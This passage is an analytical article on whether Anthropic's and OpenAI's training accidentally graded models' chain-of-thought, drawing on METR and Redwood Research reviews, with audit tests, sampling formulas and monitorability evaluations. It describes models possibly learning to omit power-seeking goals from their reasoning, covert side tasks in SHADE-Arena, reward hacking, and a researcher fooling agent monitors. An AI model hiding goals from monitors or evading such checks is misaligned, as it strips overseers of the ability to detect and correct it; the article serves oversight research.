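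METR also disclosed that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. They informally understood that the review would check only for confidential information, and METR said it had not changed any conclusion or the tone of the post as a result. METR was free to publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

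There is no sign that OpenAI used this right. But OpenAI could have blocked an unfavourable finding about how it trained GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, because such a finding would almost certainly have relied on nonpublic information. Its absence from the published post is therefore weaker evidence than if METR had been free to publish.

### From assurance to evidence

*We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that outsiders have no reason to trust a developer's claim about what happened during training, even if the developer investigated competently, because the proof is sensitive information that the company cannot publish. It also argues that developers are unlikely to look hard enough without an incentive, because the teams responsible are already rushed. If this is right, a more detailed public statement would not be enough, and someone independent would have to inspect the records.

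For direct pressure, the inspection could use a simple test. Take a prompt x from training and an answer or series of actions y, and give the grader two different traces, c and c′. If the reward ignores the reasoning, then:

reward(x, c, y) = reward(x, c′, y)

An auditor could replace an innocent trace with an admission of cheating, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the rewards. Any consistent difference would reveal direct pressure, whether or not the developer intended it. A language model used as a grader may score identical texts slightly differently, so the auditor would have to repeat each comparison to separate a real difference from noise. Even small differences would matter, since a formula like R1's can magnify them.

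A company may use a very large number of training tasks, each with its own grading code, so the auditor would have to sample. If a share p of the tasks has a faulty grader and the auditor tests n tasks at random, then:

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of tasks have faults, an auditor who samples 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, but would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance if only 0.1% have faults. The sample has to come from the code and data the developer used in training, because the developer may have repaired a grader after it had already affected the model.

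Testing the graders would not detect habits the model copied from its supervised data. To find those, the auditor would need to know which models wrote the reasoning in that data, how their developers had trained them, and what rules decided which traces to keep. Comparing samples of discarded and retained traces would show whether a filter had favoured traces that left things out. Spillover is even harder to detect, because records of a grader's inputs cannot reveal it. The auditor would need to run experiments or tests on the model.

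For the Frontier Risk Report, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR also found that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An auditor with similar access could examine graders. METR's current proposals for assessing companies include an analysis of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. METR began a second round of company assessments in August 2026.

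Outside review of a company's own analysis is a smaller step than inspection of its grading records. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's account of its accidental grading, discussed it with OpenAI staff and mostly agreed with it. Redwood has offered to do the same for other frontier developers. Such a review can find a weak inference or a missing experiment, but inspecting the records would test the facts behind the analysis.

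### Legal duties and voluntary access

Regulation already gives developers some reason to examine these risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company assesses and reduces risks from models covered by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, because those might circumvent oversight. A model that has learned to keep misbehaviour out of its reasoning could pose this risk.

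But a company can assess such a risk itself without letting anyone else test its graders. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol through an arrangement with OpenAI, which METR described as a prototype without a formal oversight relationship. In September 2026, Pachocki called for companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become widely mandated standards for continued development, enforced by third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies. To check an assurance about reasoning, those auditors would need the grading code, the history of the training data and the right to publish their findings. METR's list of what OpenAI had provided for GPT-5.6 Sol included neither the code nor the data, and METR's right to publish was limited.

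## Accidental grading of reasoning in released models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to correct their beliefs about how they trained their own models. Anthropic's first correction followed questions from an outside reviewer. Later corrections at both companies concerned software bugs that had passed the models' reasoning to graders.

### Claude Opus 4

In August 2025, METR began reviewing a draft of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, a model the company had released in May. METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist much like the one it had sent OpenAI, asking it to confirm, among other things, that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about scheming, deception, reward hacking or other misaligned behaviour.

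According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

In the final version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that the training of Opus 4 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in their reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against such training pressure, and it says that internal miscommunications about the subject became clear only when METR asked. The pressure did not come from a software fault. Anthropic also says that it has moved away from such pressure in newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and that working with METR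 helped speed up some changes in its practices.

METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. Interviews can expose a company that is hiding something its staff know, but they are less useful when the staff share the company's mistaken belief, because their answers will match. The request for details worked better because it made Anthropic check again.

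METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. But it was less persuaded by Anthropic's argument that a model with a deceptive motive would have shown signs of it somewhere in its reasoning. Opus 4 might have learned in training not to write about such a motive, and METR thought this especially plausible if there had been training pressure on its chain of thought.

### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

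Anthropic reported another case in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It said it had tried to avoid directly influencing the content of the model's reasoning during RL, but a technical error let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (attempts at a task). These episodes fell disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

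The share is tiny, but a grader has more reason to object to a model's reasoning on such requests than on most others. The timing also matters because the model had less training left to dilute the effect.

Anthropic reported this fault at the model's launch, but the same model had a second fault that the card did not mention. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April for Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the CoT in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. In some cases, the code included preference models, a type of reward model. The error occurred only in three kinds of training environment: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

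In a training run of a million episodes, the first fault would have affected fewer than 100 episodes and the second about 80,000, or 8%. Anthropic gave the 8% figure for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research later applied it to all three models, which is more than Anthropic stated.

Opus 4.6 had been on the market for two months when Anthropic disclosed the accidental grading in April. Anthropic had revised the model's system card on four dates up to 6 March, partly to correct benchmark scores by fractions of a percentage point. None of these revisions mentioned the grading, a more serious error, probably because Anthropic had not yet found it. Anthropic redacted some of the text around its April account to protect intellectual property, so the public version is incomplete.

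Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined the environments for reward hacks and for mismatches between instructions and rewards, and it fixed numerous problems. During training, it monitored the model's episodes. In a test on realistic reward hacks, a key component of that monitoring detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. But these checks looked for badly designed tasks and bad behaviour by the model, so they may miss cases where a well-designed task sends the grader too much text and the model does the task honestly.

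Anthropic disclosed two other influences on Mythos Preview's reasoning in the same document. Some of the supervised training data came from transcripts of earlier models and had passed through filters that could read the CoT. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic doesn't name them, but Opus 4 fits the description. Some of the pressure that METR's questions revealed may therefore have reached Mythos Preview through imitation, regardless of the newer fault's effect.

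The larger fault may also have continued after its disclosure. Commenters on Redwood Research's post about the Anthropic cases, one of them drawing on the Opus 4.8 system card, reported that the fault also affected Claude Opus 4.7, in 7.8% of episodes, and Opus 4.8 much less. If the figures are right, Anthropic released another model with almost the same level of exposure after learning of the problem. Perhaps it had already done much of the training for Opus 4.7 by then.

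### Whether the graders used what they saw

A commenter on the same post argued that the larger fault could not have mattered, because a grader for office work or computer use only needs to check whether the model completed the task. Another replied that developers often give a reward model instructions about general good conduct, which would lead it to penalise a stated intention to misbehave. Even a reward model that judged only task completion might mark down a trace that contained a plan to cheat.

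Anthropic's own account supports the reply, since Anthropic says that preference models saw some of the reasoning and that the error would have applied some supervision to it. Reasoning can also affect the reward when the grader is an ordinary program. Suppose a grader for a physics problem searches the text it receives for the correct number. If that text includes the CoT, a model that considers five candidate answers in its reasoning could earn the reward even when its final answer is wrong. Training would then put direct pressure on the CoT to list many candidates, but not to hide anything.

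So this fault could have affected the reward in 8% of episodes, but it may have done so in fewer. To judge how much it matters for monitoring, an evaluator would want to know how many of the exposed episodes went to preference models and how many to programs, and what each program did with the extra text.

### OpenAI's scan of past training runs

OpenAI's disclosure followed in May 2026 and covered GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models. The graders were language models that scored transcripts of a model's attempts, and these scores fed into the reward. Contrary to OpenAI's policy, some transcripts included the chain of thought.

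According to Redwood Research, OpenAI discovered this after it built a system to automatically detect training on the CoT and used it to scan earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (episodes). Redwood could not tell whether this meant 1.5% of all the model's RL or of only one portion, in which case the share of the whole would be smaller.

GPT-5.1 Instant came out in November 2025, about six months before the disclosure. OpenAI's usual checks had evidently missed the problem through several releases, and it was found only with a tool built to detect it.

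Outsiders had missed it as well. In April, when Redwood Research criticised Anthropic, it also applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Redwood noted that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave, citing o3, and said it had heard that OpenAI staff were putting a lot of effort into preventing training on the CoT. Both points may well have been correct, but o3 was not one of the affected models, and staff effort does not guarantee that the CoT is kept out of every grader's input.

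### How a developer can detect exposure

The simplest way to look for this kind of fault is to read the exact input to the reward function or reward model. Ordinary training logs aren't enough, because they may show the reasoning whether or not the grader received it. Redwood Research estimates that reading 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% fault.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, used for an auditor who samples tasks, supports this estimate if p is the share of exposed episodes and n is the number of samples.

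| Fault | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, first fault | 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

Anthropic put the first Opus 4.6 fault at less than 0.01%, so the last row is slightly optimistic. The row for GPT-5.4 Thinking assumes that the 1.5% refers to all of its RL.

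The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises any exposed CoT they see. Redwood's estimate is conditional on someone having told the inspector to look for it. An inspector looking for something else might miss it, since a grader's input can be long and reasoning can look much like the rest of a transcript. If the inspector noticed only one exposed sample in ten, the chance of catching the 8% fault with 100 samples would fall from nearly 100% to about 55%.

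Sampling at random across the whole run is a poor way to find rare faults. The first Opus 4.6 fault affected only requests for reports on misuse topics. If every such request went to the faulty grader, reading one would have revealed the fault. Reading a few inputs from each kind of task can therefore find a fault that 100 random samples would almost certainly miss. Redwood also suggests extra inspection of the parts of training that influence the model most, such as the end.

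Redwood also proposes changing only the CoT and checking whether the reward changes, which is the test an outside auditor could use. A developer can automate this test and run it on a very large number of episodes. It shows whether the reasoning affected the score, whereas reading the inputs only shows whether a grader had access to the reasoning.

If the grader is a language model, the number of repetitions the developer needs depends on how much the grader's scores vary at random. Suppose it uses a ten-point scale and its scores for identical text have a standard deviation of one point. If the CoT shifts the average score by a full point, about 8 pairs of scores are enough for the shift to equal twice its standard error. A shift of a tenth of a point would take about 800 pairs.

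The choice of replacement text matters just as much. If the developer replaces one innocent trace with another, a grader that penalizes only admissions of cheating will give both the same score and appear to ignore the reasoning. The developer therefore has to insert the kind of statement a grader might penalize, and perhaps also the kind it might reward.

Both methods, as Redwood Research describes them, use episodes from training, but a developer may not have a representative sample before the first large run. A commenter on Redwood's post suggested an integration test, a routine automated check that the parts of a system work together before anyone uses it. For example, the test could put a unique nonsense word in the reasoning of a dummy episode and stop the launch if that word appeared in the grader's input. Such a test could cover every environment, so a fault affecting 0.01% of episodes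 would be as easy to catch as one affecting 8%. It would still miss an environment that somebody added later without running the test.

### Redwood Research's criticism

Redwood Research's main complaint was that Anthropic had let the same kind of error happen again. It argued that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the small fault in Opus 4.6, to rule out further exposure of the CoT. Redwood estimated that noticing the larger fault in the 4.6 models would have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken about two person-weeks.

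Redwood speculates that the cause was many groups building training environments in parallel, any of which could expose the CoT by mistake, with nobody directly responsible for checking them all. The time estimates are also an outsider's and cover only this one error. Similar protection against every comparable mistake would take a company much more time.

The criticism is mainly about the consequences of such errors in more dangerous models. Developers use safety tests to decide whether to release a model, and a test is much less informative if training has accidentally rewarded the model for looking good on it. Redwood gives the example of honeypots, situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving when it thinks it can get away with it. Training on similar-looking situations might teach the model to recognise the test. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more common as companies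 hand development work to AI systems, which tend to do well only on what somebody might check.

Anthropic wrote that the errors it had found while developing Mythos Preview did not pose significant safety risks at that model's level of capability, but conceded that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Redwood Research noted that Anthropic's case that its models were safe relied little on monitoring their reasoning, so protecting the CoT had not been a top priority. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* supports this, stating that monitoring a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to detect whether the model is attempting something harmful. Redwood also did not consider the incidents representative of how carefully Anthropic did its safety work in general, and thought the company took more care over the central parts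 of its safety plan.

The qualification makes the incidents less alarming for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had said in its 2025 pilot report that it was moving away from pressure on the CoT so that it could rely somewhat more on its models' reasoning in future assessments, and the later faults made that harder. Outside evaluators may depend on the reasoning more than Anthropic does, since they lack its access to training data and to the model's internals.

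After OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research extended the criticism to AI companies in general. It thought automatic detection might well solve this particular problem at OpenAI, but it was more concerned that companies had no reliable way to prevent similar errors from affecting several frontier models before anyone noticed.

### Sincere statements that were wrong

Two of Anthropic's statements were misleading. It told METR that the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning was negligible. It later reported in the Opus 4.6 system card a fault in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, which was accurate for that fault but left out the larger one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to deceive anyone, and it published both corrections itself. It did not know enough about its own training when it made the statements.

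In both cases, the correction came after the model's release and revealed more pressure or exposure than Anthropic had first reported. OpenAI's scan likewise found faults in models that people were already using. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed the fault on the day it announced the model, but its staff were already using the model widely.

Other assurances have held up so far. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought in Opus 4.5, and its April list of affected models did not include Opus 4.5. Anthropic had evidently reviewed earlier models by then, so the omission is some evidence that the assurance was correct. OpenAI's answers to METR about GPT-5 have not been contradicted either, since GPT-5 was not among the affected models OpenAI listed in May.

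Anthropic and OpenAI told METR for its Frontier Risk Report that they had not intentionally trained reasoning to look legible. By March 2026, both had released models whose reasoning had reached graders by accident. Their statement could still be true, because it covered only intentional training, but an evaluator who took it to mean that no grader had read the reasoning would have been wrong.

A developer's assurance is therefore more credible if it has searched for exposure and can describe the search. A useful description would give the date, the method and the training runs covered, and say whether the search included filters on supervised data. If a developer has never searched its past runs, its statement that no reward depended on the reasoning means only that it knows of no such reward. Its silence about accidents is also weak evidence that there were none, since Anthropic and OpenAI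 would have had nothing to disclose if they had not looked.

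## Whether the accidental grading changed the models

A grader that receives a model's reasoning may ignore it, and a reward that depends only slightly on the reasoning may be too weak to change how the model reasons. OpenAI investigated both possibilities after it found that it had accidentally graded reasoning during training. Its May 2026 post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research reviewed a draft and mostly agreed, and OpenAI edited the post to address the most important criticisms.

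### OpenAI's evidence

According to Redwood Research, OpenAI first compared graders that could see the chain of thought (CoT) with graders that could not. Two language models never agree on every score, so as a baseline OpenAI measured how often two versions of the grader that couldn't see the CoT agreed when given slightly different instructions. The grader that saw the CoT agreed with the one that didn't about as often as those two versions agreed with each other. Seeing the CoT therefore had no more visible effect on the scores than a small change in the wording of the instructions.

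OpenAI also tracked its monitorability score, which summarizes how well a monitor does on a set of tests, through the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant for comparison and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories.

The missing comparison matters because many things besides the grading can affect the score during a stage of training. For instance, longer traces are typically easier to monitor, so if a model's traces grew longer during the same stage, this could offset some damage from the grading and leave the score unchanged. Repeating the training without the grading can separate the two effects, but GPT-5.4 Thinking was only measured before and after the stage.

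In a third line of work, OpenAI deliberately rewarded some property of the CoT, such as sounding more confident, in several experiments with different amounts of RL. The training was not enough to change these properties. All but one of the experiments had more samples under this pressure than any released model did, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The exception is weaker evidence, since a released model could have had at least as many affected samples.

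Measurements of CoT controllability, or how often a model follows instructions about its reasoning, support the same conclusion. This rate might rise in a model that had learned to manage what its trace reveals. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports, from OpenAI's system card, that with traces of 10,000 characters the rate was 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which was not on OpenAI's list of affected models. The difference is too small to suggest that GPT-5.4 Thinking had gained much control.

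GPT-5.4 Thinking's drops on the memory and scheming tests, for which OpenAI suspected faulty scoring, are harder to interpret. A drop from one model to the next can have many causes, and no evidence links these drops to the grading. But scheming is close to the subject where a grader would be most likely to penalise candour, so better tests in that area would have made the case stronger.

### What the tests could miss

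Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern that the news had added about deploying the affected models. If the news had raised someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 2%, for example, the evidence would lower it to 1.2%. This is different from an 80% chance that the grading didn't change the models.

One remaining concern is that the models may have stopped mentioning power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying, in their reasoning. Redwood tentatively put the chance at roughly 3%. It did not think such a change would much affect the direct danger from these models. But researchers could miss evidence that a model is misaligned, the model could misbehave in subtle ways, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem.

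Redwood described a scenario that would fit all of OpenAI's published results. In this scenario, GPT-5.4 Thinking has power-seeking goals and refers to them in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores. The grader gives those trajectories a lower reward, and the CoT doesn't affect the reward in the rest. During training, the model learns to leave its goals out of its reasoning. Little else in its reasoning changes, so the monitorability score stays the same.

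The comparison of graders would also miss this. A grader that reacted to the CoT in 0.1% of cases would disagree with the blind grader at most 0.1 percentage points more often. Redwood thinks that two blind graders with different instructions could plausibly disagree 3% of the time, and that the test therefore could not rule out even an effect on 1% of scores.

If the 1.5% refers to all of the model's RL, the share of trajectories penalised in this scenario is

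1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

This is about one trajectory in 67,000. Redwood's review gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. That figure would be correct if the grader had penalised 1% of the trajectories it scored, and the review does use 1% when it estimates how many tokens the grading could have affected. That estimate also uses Redwood's guess that the whole run might have had ten trillion tokens.

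| Share of graded trajectories penalised | Share of all trajectories | Tokens affected in a run of ten trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in the scenario | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 150 million |
| 1%, as in the token estimate | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 billion |

In another of Redwood's scenarios, the grader has a slight bias that isn't tied to any subject. It mostly ignores the CoT, but 1% of the time the CoT moves the score by one point on a ten-point scale. The comparison of graders could miss this too, but Redwood expects that the monitorability score would probably show the damage if it were dangerous. The scenario about power-seeking goals is more troubling because a single kind of statement could disappear from the CoT without changing the test results.

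OpenAI could test for that problem more directly by changing only the CoT. If it inserted an admission of power-seeking goals into each of several hundred traces, every trace, rather than one in a thousand, would contain something that could change the grader's score.

Staff could also have noticed the statements themselves. If 0.1% of traces mentioned power-seeking goals, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such trace. Redwood considers it plausible that OpenAI's employees, or models searching for anomalies, had read enough traces to rule out the scenario. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood adds that readers might not notice the loss of something subtler than an open statement about seeking power.

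Even if the scenario were true, monitoring might still serve its most urgent purpose, stopping harmful actions. Redwood thinks the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, about as reliably as if the grading had never happened. But evaluators would have lost the statements that could have revealed bad goals before the model acted on them.

### How far a weak signal can go

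Whether a tiny effect on the reward matters depends on how long training continues. To compare a very large run under weak pressure with a smaller run under strong pressure, Redwood Research assumes that the effect scales linearly:

equivalent trajectories = N × (standard deviation of the CoT's effect on the reward ÷ standard deviation of the whole reward)

N is the number of trajectories in the real run. The result is the number of trajectories that would change the CoT about as much if the reward varied only because of the CoT. With a ratio of 1 in 10,000, a run of 100 million trajectories would change the CoT about as much as 10,000 trajectories graded only on their CoT.

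The assumption of linear scaling follows from the update rule. Each attempt moves the weights in proportion to its advantage, so a part of the reward that is one ten-thousandth as large moves them, on average, one ten-thousandth as far in its own direction. If the steps are small, these movements add up. Redwood says it would expect this from the simplest policy-gradient methods with small steps. It knows of no strong evidence against linear scaling, but thinks companies' RL teams probably know much more about it.

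Linear scaling can fail if something pulls the model back, such as a penalty for moving away from its starting point or ungraded tasks that reward candid reasoning.

Training also has few chances to penalize a statement that the model rarely makes. Suppose the candid option in the two-option example with the candid and silent agents starts at 0.1% instead of 90%, with the same penalty of 0.5 and the same step size. If the grader sees every attempt, the candid share takes about 250 updates to halve. If it sees only 1.5% of attempts, halving takes nearly 17,000 updates, and falling to a tenth of the original share takes nine times as long as halving. The number of updates depends on an arbitrary step size, but the slowdown does not.

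This supports Redwood's view that the scenario is unlikely but does not rule it out. 17,000 updates may be many or few compared with the real run, and a real model could stop making the statement after being penalised for something similar.

Outsiders need to know the size of the real run, but OpenAI keeps it secret for commercial reasons. Redwood calls it the most important fact missing from the post and notes that the post's writers certainly know it. At the same ratio of 1 in 10,000, the pressure in a run of 10 million trajectories would be equivalent to 1,000 trajectories of pure CoT grading, which might be harmless. In a run of 10 billion, it would be equivalent to a million. The comparison of graders would look the same in both cases.

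Redwood thought that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the run could plausibly involve more RL, on a more capable model, than almost all the research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. The corrected share is ten times smaller, which makes the scenario somewhat less worrying, but outsiders' estimates of the run's size could easily be off by more than a factor of ten.

A firm bound would also require knowing how much pressure does damage. OpenAI's experiments with deliberate grading come closest to measuring this. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than the released models, which partly avoids the problem of the secret run size. Redwood found the experiments compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested. But a model may change its tone at a different rate than it stops mentioning its goals, and Redwood wants OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to whether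 a model mentions its goals.

To make the first test more informative, Redwood also asked OpenAI to publish the average difference in reward between graders with and without the CoT, taken over several versions of the instructions and divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This would show roughly how much of the reward the CoT explained, whereas a rate of agreement only shows how often the graders differed. Even a small upper limit would leave some doubt, because Redwood considers it reasonable to expect effects of very different sizes. Ruling out a 1% effect would still leave a notable chance of one around 0.1%.

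### Trusting what OpenAI could not share

The 80% figure also depends on how a reader treats facts that OpenAI did not disclose. Redwood Research considered three approaches and reached a different verdict under each:

- A reader can assume the best, meaning that the missing facts probably support OpenAI's conclusion. The post then looks very reasonable.
- A reader can ignore claims for which OpenAI gives no evidence and judge only what remains. The post looks somewhat worse, because in several places OpenAI's staff say that something is fine without showing why. This is closest to what Redwood did.
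- A reader can assume the worst, meaning that OpenAI would choose what to report in order to persuade people that monitorability was unharmed. Redwood says the post is "absolutely not convincing" by this standard.

Readers will treat the staff's private reasons for doubting the power-seeking scenario differently depending on their approach. A reader who assumes the best can dismiss the scenario. One who ignores undefended claims leaves its probability unchanged. One who assumes the worst also asks whether OpenAI ran other tests and left out the results.

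Redwood did not accuse OpenAI of selective reporting, and it praised the company for publishing the problem and inviting criticism. While writing its initial draft, Redwood struggled to evaluate key claims because information was missing, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. How much trust is sensible depends on the consequences of being wrong. Redwood thinks current models are not capable enough for their misalignment to pose catastrophic risks directly, so a mistake about GPT-5.4 Thinking would be tolerable. The same trust would be much harder to justify for a more dangerous model whose developer relied on CoT monitoring as a main safeguard.

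### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's exposure was larger than OpenAI's, at about 8% of RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic has published less about whether the grading changed its models. It wrote in April 2026, "We do not know whether this issue significantly affects Mythos Preview's reasoning," but considered it plausible that the fault had affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets.

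One result is consistent with such an effect. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task alongside its main task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long chains of thought, earlier models almost never succeeded, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control the contents of its reasoning.

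The other results were mixed. On Minimal-LinuxBench, a similar private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the models, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the set-up. Anthropic also told models a password and had an AI agent try to extract it over a long conversation. No recent model kept the password secret reliably. Opus 4.6 did best, and Mythos Preview did about as well as Opus 4.5.

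None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the fault. Opus 4.6 had the same fault as Mythos Preview, so a difference between them is more likely to come from something else, such as Mythos Preview's greater general ability. Opus 4.5 was not on Anthropic's list of affected models, yet it kept the password about as well as Mythos Preview. Training a second version of Mythos Preview without the fault would have provided the kind of evidence OpenAI obtained for GPT-5.4 Instant.

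Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview might be better than Opus 4.6 at evading monitoring, but that this ability was still low. It was moderately confident that monitoring would be reliable in most situations. It also warned that a model might conceal a goal acquired in training more easily than the secret in these tests, because the secret was in the prompt, where the model is more likely to repeat it.

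In May, Anthropic published tests designed specifically to look for damage from accidental grading in Claude Opus 4.8. Technical errors had exposed the reasoning in about 0.1% of that model's episodes. Anthropic gave the model and its predecessors difficult questions, along with instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. Opus 4.8 had one of the lowest controllability scores, comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

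Among the Claude models, controllability peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and then declined with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The fault could explain the results for three of these models, since Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had it and Opus 4.8 had very little exposure. It doesn't explain the result for Opus 4.7, which had lower controllability than Mythos Preview despite almost the same reported exposure (7.8%).

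Comparisons between companies weaken the explanation further. According to The Decoder, scores in the study behind the controllability measure ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek's R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet graders had put pressure on R1's reasoning, and Anthropic has acknowledged training pressure on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning too. The study also found that RL on tasks with checkable answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten, which could easily mask a small effect of grading.

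Anthropic also used some of OpenAI's public monitorability tests. In one type, the model solves mathematics and physics problems that have a limited number of known solutions, and a language model checks whether the reasoning states one of them. Opus 4.8 did about as well as the other Claude models. But this test mainly covers reasoning that a model needs to write out to solve the problem, whereas the losses Redwood worries about concern things the model can easily leave out.

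A different type of test might have provided more evidence about such omissions. It changes something in the prompt and checks whether the trace accounts for the resulting change in behaviour. Anthropic ran these tests but didn't report the results, which were uninformative because the prompt changes had too little effect on recent Claude models.

Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.8 hid information in its choice of words. It trained one copy of the underlying model on about 9,000 mathematics transcripts with their original reasoning, and another on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased. The two did about equally well, so the original wording probably contained no hidden code that the model needed. The reasoning came from an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8, but Anthropic expected similar results for the final version. The test doesn't show whether the model had learned to leave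 a subject out of its reasoning entirely.

### Greenblatt's guess

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into words in their chains of thought than OpenAI's models do. He thinks this is largely because Anthropic's training has, in effect, optimized against the chain of thought, but that the accidental grading was not the main cause.

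He proposes two other causes. Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the thinking and answer fields, and sometimes think in the answer. Developers grade answers, so a model that learns to write acceptable thoughts in its answers may carry that habit into its reasoning. The examples that a model imitates before RL may also include cases where the writer clearly worked something out without writing it down. A model trained on them could learn to leave its own reasoning unwritten in general.

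Greenblatt argues for the guess but doesn't measure how much each cause contributes. Anthropic has independently described his first mechanism as a possibility. It reports that Mythos Preview occasionally writes text resembling its reasoning in messages to users, and says that training applied to those messages could make the reasoning itself more user-friendly and less likely to mention secrets. This makes the mechanism more credible but doesn't show that it matters more than the fault.

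Anthropic's results are also compatible with Redwood's view that training against the chain of thought mostly changes propensity, since Opus 4.8 still wrote out its solutions to mathematics and physics problems about as often as other Claude models.

Anthropic could test the guess on Mythos Preview, because the fault affected only three kinds of task. A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether CoT controllability differed between these tasks and software engineering. Anthropic could measure how often the model's reasoning mentions things it could leave out on each kind of task, and do the same with Opus 4.5 to account for differences between the tasks. If the accidental grading was the main cause, Mythos Preview's reasoning should mention such things less often mainly on the affected tasks. If Greenblatt is right, the reduction should be about the same on all tasks, although a similar pattern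 would appear if the model learned the habit on the affected tasks and carried it over to the rest.

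## Tests on the finished model: what they show about it and about its training

Evaluators who cannot inspect a developer's graders or training data can still test the model it releases. OpenAI has led work on two large sets of tests, one measuring how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning and the other measuring how well a model can control what it writes there. Inferring what happened in training from the results is much harder.

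### Three ways to get an answer key

To test a monitor, researchers need a way of knowing what the model did that doesn't depend on its trace. *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which OpenAI introduced the first set in December 2025, uses three:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In one, the model diagnoses a patient from case notes, and the researchers add the patient's own guess. If the guess makes the model more likely to give that diagnosis, a monitor should find its influence in the trace.
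- Process tests use problems with only a few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts listed three valid routes to the answer. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for one of these routes in the trace.
- Outcome-property tests concern behaviour that the researchers can check from the result. In one, the coding task is impossible, so if the software tests pass, the model must have cheated.

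OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) counts 13 evaluations, which contain 24 test environments. The score for each is called g-mean squared:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts. A monitor flags 80 of these and 45 of the 900 honest attempts. Its true positive rate is 0.80 and its true negative rate is 0.95, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.76. A monitor that flagged attempts by coin toss would score 0.25, and one that flagged everything would score 0.

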